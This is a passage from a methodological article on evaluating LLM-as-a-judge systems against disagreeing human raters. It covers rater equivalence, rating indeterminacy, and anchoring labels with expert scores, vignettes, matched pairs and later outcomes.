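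Disagreement also depended heavily on the question. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely raters agree (1 is perfect agreement), was .615 for political affiliation but only .025 for policy guidelines. On the policy question, one pair of raters had a negative correlation (−.17). Raters may have understood this question differently, in which case better instructions would help more than a severity correction.

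"Unsure" was not the most probable answer at any level of harm, so the three-point scale worked almost like a choice between yes and no. Niu and colleagues suggest removing the middle category or defining it more clearly.

They also report strong evidence that the questions measure several dimensions. The first component of the residuals explained 27% of their variance. With six questions, that is an eigenvalue of about 1.6, below their own guideline of 2 for a sign of a second dimension. A factor analysis supports the claim better, because a single factor described the answers poorly. However, the overall safety rating may explain part of that poor fit. If it is set to unsafe whenever any other answer is unsafe, as the combined rating in *GRASP* is, the six ratings are not separate pieces of evidence.

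These checks all concern the questions, and none tests whether the raters divide into groups that judge safety differently. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether one safety scale can represent all the raters. Five people would be too few to answer this for a rater pool as varied as the one in DICES.

### Testing a judge without a single label

If disagreement is legitimate, a developer can test the judge against each rater separately and average the results. Resnick and colleagues summarise this as "average the scores, don't score against the average label". Suppose 90% of raters would pass each answer in the first half of a dataset and 60% would pass each one in the second half. Judge X passes only the first half, and Judge Y passes only the second.

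| Target | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label of a large panel | 50% | 50% |
| Individual raters, averaged | 65% | 35% |

The majority label is "pass" for every answer, so it doesn't show that Judge Y contradicts nine people in ten on half of the dataset. Majority labels can also inflate a score. If 60% of raters would pass any given answer, a judge that passes everything agrees with 60% of individual ratings, 65% of majority labels from three raters, and 68% of those from five. The figure approaches 100% as the panel grows.

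If the judge gives probabilities, the developer can compare them with the whole distribution of ratings. One common measure is *cross-entropy*, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the judge gave to the rating a person chose. Lower scores are better. If 60% of raters would pass an answer, a judge that gives a pass a probability of 60% scores 0.67, and one that gives it 99% scores 1.85. The comparison requires many ratings per item, since three raters can only produce shares of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

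Both methods treat each rating as a valid judgement, so careless answers count as perspectives, and the pool of raters must resemble the people whose views matter. If there is a right answer and every error is equally serious, Resnick and colleagues find no theoretically justified way to score a judge from human labels alone.

Reporting results for each group avoids mixing different standards. In the helpfulness example, a judge that passes every complete answer agrees with 100% of Raters 1 and 2's labels and 50% of Raters 3 and 4's. Neither the average of 75% nor a corrected label shows which standard the judge follows. The developer can still correct for severity within a group whose members share a standard. However, each group has fewer ratings, so the results are less precise.

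### How many raters a judge is worth

*Rater equivalence*, which Resnick and colleagues introduce, is the smallest panel of people that predicts another person's rating as well as the judge does. To calculate it, the developer

1. sets aside one rating of each item and measures how well the judge predicts it;
2. draws one of the remaining ratings and measures how well that predicts the same target;
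3. repeats step 2 with combined ratings from two people, three people and so on, averaging over many random draws;
4. finds the panel size at which people match the judge.

In one illustration, a judge has a rater equivalence of 1.96, meaning it is as good as a panel with two raters for 96% of items and one rater for the rest. This figure is easier to interpret than a kappa of 0.6, and it comes from scoring the judge and the human raters against the same target.

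The result depends on how the developer combines the ratings. A poor method weakens the human panel and makes the judge look better, so Resnick and colleagues derive a method that is optimal for cross-entropy. The number of ratings per item also limits the size of the panel, since with three ratings, one is the target and at most two can form the panel.

Rater equivalence is higher for a judge that follows the larger camp. Suppose 70% of a large pool passes complete answers and 30% passes short ones, and the four types of answer are equally common, as before. A judge that follows the larger camp agrees with a random rater 85% of the time, more than any panel that decides by majority vote. A judge that follows the smaller camp agrees 65% of the time, less than the 79% for a single randomly chosen rater. The first judge is therefore equivalent to infinitely many raters and the second to less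 than one, although both apply their standards perfectly.

### When a rater would accept more than one answer

Two people can give different ratings even if they judge an item the same way. If both think "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels for a comment but must choose one, they may choose differently. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. They distinguish a *forced choice* from a *response set*, which contains every rating the person considers reasonable.

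Raters' forced choices do not determine their response sets, the labels each rater considers reasonable. Suppose that 30% of raters choose "toxic" for a comment. If the other 70% all reject that label, then 30% of raters consider it reasonable. If 30% of the remaining raters would also have accepted it, the share is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 51%. A platform that removes comments when at least half of raters consider "toxic" reasonable would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the forced choices are identical.

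Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with nine commercial language models as judges. They asked the models for both forced choices and response sets, and found that the judges resolved indeterminacy very differently. On the fluency of SummEval summaries, for example, the estimated probability that a judge who chose the negative label would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53.

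They then used various agreement measures to select the best judge and checked how well each selected judge performed in practice, for instance at making the same filtering decisions as people. Judges selected by standard forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets. On SummEval fluency, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate.

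The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets. They varied the probability that a person who chose the negative label would also accept the positive one, within the range they had estimated for the judges. The gap between the best forced-choice measure and the response-set measure was small until this probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. These simulations show how large the problem could be, but its true size depends on which labels people would have accepted.

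A developer does not need to collect every rating again. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items was enough to select judges almost as well as with complete response sets. For new projects, Guerdan and colleagues recommend either adding a "maybe" option and telling raters clearly when to use it, or asking them for every rating they consider reasonable.

This advice conflicts with one of Niu and colleagues' suggestions for DICES, which is to reduce the scale to yes and no. That would fit the way the five raters used the scale, but it would force anyone who thought both answers reasonable to choose one. "Unsure" may also have meant "I don't know" to some raters and "it could be either" to others. Defining the middle category is the safer remedy, because it would let later analysts distinguish uncertainty from indeterminacy.

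## Outside evidence that can fix the zero point

Ratings alone cannot determine the zero point of the quality scale, but one trusted value from outside the panel can. For example, an analyst can fix one rater's severity at 0 or one essay's quality at 6. A penalty against one group is a separate unknown, so finding it requires outside evidence about how the panel treats that group's work.

| Evidence | What it can fix | Main cost |
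|---|---|---|
| Expert scores | The panel's overall severity, and its treatment of any group whose work the expert scores | Expert time |
| Anchoring vignettes | How each rater uses the scale | Writing and testing the vignettes |
| Matched pairs | The difference in how the panel treats two groups | At least two extra ratings per pair |
| Later outcomes | The difference in how the panel treats two groups | Waiting, and accepting some candidates who would normally be rejected |

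### Expert scores as anchors

*Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment* (Eckes, 2020) used an expert's scores in two ways. Nine trained raters and one expert marked 200 examinees' answers to 15 short questions in a German listening test, following a list of acceptable answers.

Eckes fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the marks from the nine raters and the expert, fixing the expert's severity at 0. Measured against the expert, the raters' severities ranged from −0.02 to 0.26 logits, with an average of 0.15, and seven of the nine were significantly harsher. The raters accepted 54% of the answers on average, compared with 57% for the expert. If Eckes had set the nine raters' average severity to 0 instead, every examinee's estimated ability would have been 0.15 logits lower.

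To measure accuracy, Eckes replaced each mark with a 1 if it matched the expert's and a 0 if it did not, and fitted a different model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = rater accuracy + ease of marking this examinee + ease of marking this question

P is the probability of a match. The model has no term for the examinee's ability, so it evaluates the raters but cannot produce corrected labels. Overall, the nine raters matched the expert on 92.8% of answers.

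| Rater | Answers accepted | Severity (logits) | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 9 | 54% | 0.19 | 95% |
| Rater 3 | 54% | 0.19 | 92% |
| Rater 8 | 57% | −0.02 | 94% |

Raters 3 and 9 were equally severe, but Rater 9 was the most accurate of the nine and Rater 3 the least. These figures imply that, per 100 answers, Rater 9 rejected about four that the expert accepted and accepted about one that the expert rejected. Rater 3 wrongly rejected five or six and wrongly accepted two or three. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a severity estimate, but every mistake lowers accuracy. A developer therefore needs severity estimates to correct the labels and accuracy estimates to decide which raters to retrain.

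The expert's marks also helped locate a problem with Item 3, the question on which raters matched the expert least often. Rater 4 accepted 92 answers to it when the model predicted 120, and Rater 8 accepted 144 when the model predicted 125. Perhaps the list of acceptable answers was unclear. If so, the developer should fix it before adjusting anyone's scores.

An expert doesn't need to score every output. Suppose the gap between the expert's score and the panel's label has a standard deviation of one point across outputs. If the expert scores 50 outputs from each of two groups, the standard error is 0.1 points for the panel's overall severity and 0.2 points for the difference in severity between the groups. A one-point penalty against one group would be obvious, but detecting a quarter-point penalty would take about 130 outputs from each group. The developer should choose these outputs at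 random, because the panel's errors on disputed cases may not be typical.

Any bias in the expert's ratings passes through the anchor to every label. If the expert also takes a point off group B, the comparison shows no penalty, and the accuracy model counts a fair rater as inaccurate. Eckes's expert had co-written the rater manual and helped select, train and monitor the nine raters. That makes the expert an authority on what the manual means, but it also makes the expert and the raters more likely to share mistakes.

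Eckes recommends using several experts. In *Evaluating the quality of ratings in writing assessment*, Wind (2012) compared 20 raters with an expert committee on 365 essays from a high school writing test in Georgia. Committee members can still share habits they learned in the same training.

### Anchoring vignettes

An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of an invented case that every rater scores alongside the real ones. Health surveys use vignettes to find out what people mean by words such as "mild". Respondents rate their own pain and the pain of a fictional Laura, who gets a headache once a month and takes a pill for it. If respondents in one country call Laura's pain mild and those in another call it moderate, researchers adjust the self-ratings for that difference. In tests of automated judges, the vignettes could be essays or chatbot answers written to deserve particular scores.

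Vignettes can show whether a panel compresses the scale as well as how severe it is. Suppose three vignettes deserve 3, 5 and 7 on a ten-point scale, and the panel's average ratings are 4, 5 and 6. The panel is neither harsh nor lenient overall, but its ratings rise by only one point for every two points of quality, so a label of 6.5 should become 8.

The correction depends on the vignettes' intended scores of 3, 5 and 7. Without those scores, the vignettes are ordinary shared items, which link raters to one another but do not fix the zero point.

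The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) uses vignettes mostly to link experts who rate different countries. About five experts rate each country on matters such as freedom from political killings, and most experts know only one country well enough to rate it. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that any expert can rate the vignettes because they mention no country or year. The researchers wrote each vignette to fall near the boundary between two levels of the scale, and the model gives it a matching starting position between −1.5 and 1.5. Each starting position has a variance of 1, the same as for real cases, so the ratings can easily move a vignette away from where its writers placed it.

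Even for this purpose, vignettes take continual work. V-Dem can ask each expert to rate only a few, and often close to 80% of returning experts respond. After each round, the researchers look for vignettes that experts rank inconsistently, and they write new ones.

The method depends on two assumptions. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the quality being rated. *Response consistency* means that each person rates vignettes and real cases by the same standard.

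*Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) tested both assumptions with survey data from 52,388 people in ten countries. Depending on the topic, only 44% to 70% of respondents ranked the five vignettes in the intended order, even when ties counted as correct. A stricter test of whether different groups saw the same distances between vignettes rejected equivalence for all eight topics, and for all five topics in a separate American survey.

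With samples this large, even trivial differences can cause a failure on such a test, but the differences between countries were also large. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues suggest that they might arise because an annual visit to the doctor may be a sign of good care in a rich country and of illness in a poor one.

The evidence on response consistency was more encouraging. For vision and mobility, the researchers could compare the thresholds implied by the vignettes with those based on eye tests and timed walks. However, they cite an earlier study of older people in England that found violations of both assumptions.

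*Anchoring vignette*, a study of the method's strengths and weaknesses, found that failures of equivalence made the corrected data worse, and that vignettes removed less bias than forced-choice questions, which aim to prevent it. Vignettes have worked better with some expert panels. In *Anchoring the Experts*, Bakker, Edwards and colleagues (2014) gave them to experts who place political parties on a left–right scale and found only limited differences between countries.

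Both assumptions could fail when people rate AI outputs. Suppose a short chatbot answer is meant to deserve a 6, but raters who value brevity give it an 8 and raters who value completeness give it a 4. The model would treat the first group as two points too lenient and the second as two points too harsh, and would adjust all their other ratings too, including those on which the groups agree. Raters might also take more care with a vignette if they recognise it as a test.

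Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues checked for this problem in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*. They had people describe and rate their own health, then, in a later interview, rate vignettes that were really descriptions of themselves. A developer could similarly have raters score an output as ordinary work and later score it again as a vignette.

Even if both assumptions hold, vignettes that don't identify a group cannot reveal a penalty against that group. To detect such a penalty, a developer has to vary the group while keeping the work the same.

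### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair test, raters score two versions of the same work that differ in one detail, such as the writer's name, dialect or university. Quinn tested teachers this way in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*. According to The Hechinger Report, more than 1,500 teachers each read a second-grade boy's 22-word account of his weekend. The two versions were nearly identical, but one signalled that the author was Black and the other that he was white.

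Teachers rated the writing lower if the author seemed to be Black when they used a vague scale to judge whether it was at grade level. Quinn found no evidence of bias when they used a rubric with specific criteria. About 37% of teachers said the writing met the rubric's guidelines, according to Education Week (2020). Teachers' implicit and explicit racial attitudes did not predict the size of the bias, so a survey of raters' attitudes cannot replace the experiment.

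A developer can use the measured gap to correct labels. Suppose a panel scores 200 essays in two versions, with different raters for each version. The average is 6.0 when the name suggests group A and 5.0 when it suggests group B. If ratings vary as in Kishore's example and each pair has its own two raters, the standard error of the gap is 0.07 points. The developer then fixes the penalty in the rater model at this value:

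expected rating = quality − severity − 1.0 (for group B only)

This adds one point to every corrected label for group B. In a Rasch model, the developer would first estimate the gap in logits.

The correction can change which judge looks best. The table shows each judge's correlation with the corrected labels in the earlier example, where the panel takes one point off group B. It also includes a new judge that gives group B an undeserved one-point bonus.

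| Points added to group B's labels | Fair judge | Judge biased against B | Judge biased toward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

The estimate does not have to be exact, because the fair judge ranks first once the developer adds more than about 0.6 points. But adding two points would favour the judge with the opposite bias.

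The gap shows only a difference between groups, so the panel may be harsh toward B, generous toward A, or both. Ranking the outputs does not require knowing which, but a developer who applies a pass mark also needs an expert anchor or something similar.

Adding the whole gap overcorrects if the labels contain less bias than the experiment did. Quinn's results show that a developer who measured a one-point gap on a vague scale, then collected the gold labels with a rubric, might add a point to labels that contained no penalty. The same error occurs if raters never saw the writers' names. If they saw the names on only 40% of group B's work, the average penalty is 0.4 points, and adding a full point to each of the group's labels makes their average 0.6 points too high.

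Earlier corrections can also remove part of the gap. If one rater in four takes a point off group B, the experiment shows a gap of 0.25. A developer who then drops that rater should not also add 0.25 to group B's ratings.

Dialect raises another problem because it changes the text itself. If a scoring guide requires standard grammar and the dialect version deserves to lose 0.4 points under that guide, only 0.6 points of a one-point gap between the versions is bias. The ratings cannot show whether the guide's requirement is legitimate, so someone must decide.

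A single average may also be wrong for most of the rated work. In *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*, Boring, Ottoboni and Stark (2016) found that students' bias against female instructors varied with the discipline and the student's gender. They conclude that the bias depends on too many factors to adjust for. Their data included 23,001 evaluations from a natural experiment at a French university and 43 from a randomised experiment with an online course in the United States.

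Their objection is strongest when a published estimate is applied to different raters and different work. A developer who tests their own panel on its own task avoids part of the problem, but would need many more ratings to estimate the gap separately for many kinds of work. Dividing the 200 pairs among ten topics would raise the standard error from 0.07 points for the full set to 0.23 points for each topic.

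It is usually better to prevent the bias. In Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, Quinn recommends standard rubrics. A developer can also often hide names and affiliations from the raters. Matched pairs are most useful when the labels already exist or the cue is part of the work.

### Later outcomes

Some ratings are predictions. An interview score should predict job performance, and a placement essay should predict course results. If a panel treats two groups alike, people with the same label should do about equally well later, whichever group they belong to. If group B does better at the same label, the panel may have marked it down:

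penalty against B = B's advantage in outcomes at equal labels / outcome points per label point

Suppose each additional label point is associated with 5 more points of job performance, and group B's employees perform 5 points better than group A's employees with the same label. The labels then appear to place group B one point too low, and the developer can enter this one-point difference in the rater model like a matched-pair gap.

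Outcomes do not establish how severe the panel is overall, because nothing specifies how much job performance a 6 should represent. They can still help set a pass mark, for instance by showing at which label students have an even chance of passing a course.

Random error in the labels distorts the comparison if the groups differ in average quality. Suppose the labels have a reliability of 0.75, the panel is fair, and group A deserves one point more than group B on average. By the shrinkage formula, members of group A deserve 0.25 points more on average than members of group B with the same label. They will tend to have better outcomes, so the panel will look too generous to group B.

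The bigger problem is that outcomes usually exist only for people who were selected. If labels correlate at 0.50 with later performance among all applicants, and an employer hires the top 20% by label, the correlation among those hired is only about 0.26. Citations of accepted papers are restricted in the same way. If the employer used only the label, however, hiring doesn't change the average performance at each label above the cut-off, so the formula still works for those labels.

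Hiring based on information other than the label can make a fair panel appear to penalize one group. Suppose the panel is fair, and candidates with a label of 8 later score 80 if they had strong references and 60 if they had weak ones. Half of each group had strong references. The employer hires everyone with an 8 from group A, but only those with strong references from group B.

| Group | Who gets hired with a label of 8 | Average performance of those hired |
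|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone | 70 |
| B | Only candidates with strong references | 80 |

At 5 performance points per label point, group B appears to have lost two label points that the panel never deducted. Comparing only employees with similar references would solve the problem here, but real employers rarely record everything that influenced a decision. Hiring a few candidates at random, regardless of their labels, would give cleaner evidence, but it would mean some poor hires and months or years of waiting.

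The outcome measure may have the same bias as the labels. Job performance, for example, is often measured by a supervisor's rating. If supervisors also mark group B down, its measured advantage over other people with the same labels shrinks or disappears, and the biased panel looks fair.

Developers who test judges of AI outputs can sometimes avoid selection. They can run every program a model wrote, including those the raters rejected, and check every forecast once the outcome is known. A summary's coherence or an essay's style may have no comparable outcome to check.

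### What recent studies of judges have anchored

It is hard to find studies from 2025 or 2026 that adjust human ratings with any of this evidence and then test a judge against the adjusted ratings. The closest studies use outside evidence to examine the judge and leave the human ratings unchanged.

Sachdeva and Boudol instead used human ratings as the anchor for language models. All nine of their main models were more likely than the median human to report signs of hatefulness in a comment. Across 33 models, the more capable ones were generally less likely to do so, with a correlation of .52 between severity and a general index of capability. Whether this is an improvement depends on how accurate the human scale is.

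A small amount of expert work could help settle this. The human scale was built around 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 annotations. If the people who wrote a platform's hate speech policy each answered the ten questions about all 70 comments (700 answers per person), their answers would show how far the annotators' zero point is from that policy's standard.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) anchors a judge's scale using answers from a benchmark that has an answer key. Correct answers mark the high end and incorrect answers the low end. To check these anchors, the researchers first had judges rate them without seeing the answer key. On a five-point scale, correct answers averaged 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32, so the judges could tell them apart, but far from perfectly.

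The main analysis therefore uses anchor ratings that the judges made when they could see the correct answer, although they rated the experimental answers without it. This assumes that the judges use the scale the same way in both conditions, much like the assumption of response consistency in vignettes. Developers could run the same check on human raters wherever an answer key exists.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers rewritten to introduce a particular bias. Two doctoral students checked samples to confirm that each rewrite had the intended feature and had not changed which answer was better. The study did not test whether these features also bias people. Giving the same pairs to the panel that supplies the gold labels would measure the panel's bias directly.

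*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) tested people by presenting a language model to users in different ways, and concludes that their ratings reflected expectations more than performance. To validate its automated judge, the study used three other raters who did not know which model was used for each submission or how the researchers had presented it. The judge scored submissions made with GPT models 0.33 points higher than these raters did, and those made with Claude models 0.16 points higher. Brand loyalty among the raters cannot explain this difference, because they did not know which model was used, but a shared taste for one model's style could.

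An older study, *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), did adjust the human labels. GPT-4 read each annotator's label and explanation and used a rubric to convert them into a score from 0 to 100. The new scores aligned well with experts' reference scores, although the correlation between annotators did not change. The study used the experts' scores to check the method, not to fix its zero point.

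Such studies may be rare partly because many developers want a judge to match people, whatever people's biases are. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that if alignment with humans is the goal, corrections to a judge should be relative to human preferences. If people and the judge both value a feature, removing its effect from the judge's scores would make them agree less. Correcting relative to human preferences makes sense for predicting which chatbot answer users will choose, but in an examination or a hiring decision it would preserve a penalty against group B if the panel and the judge both applied it.
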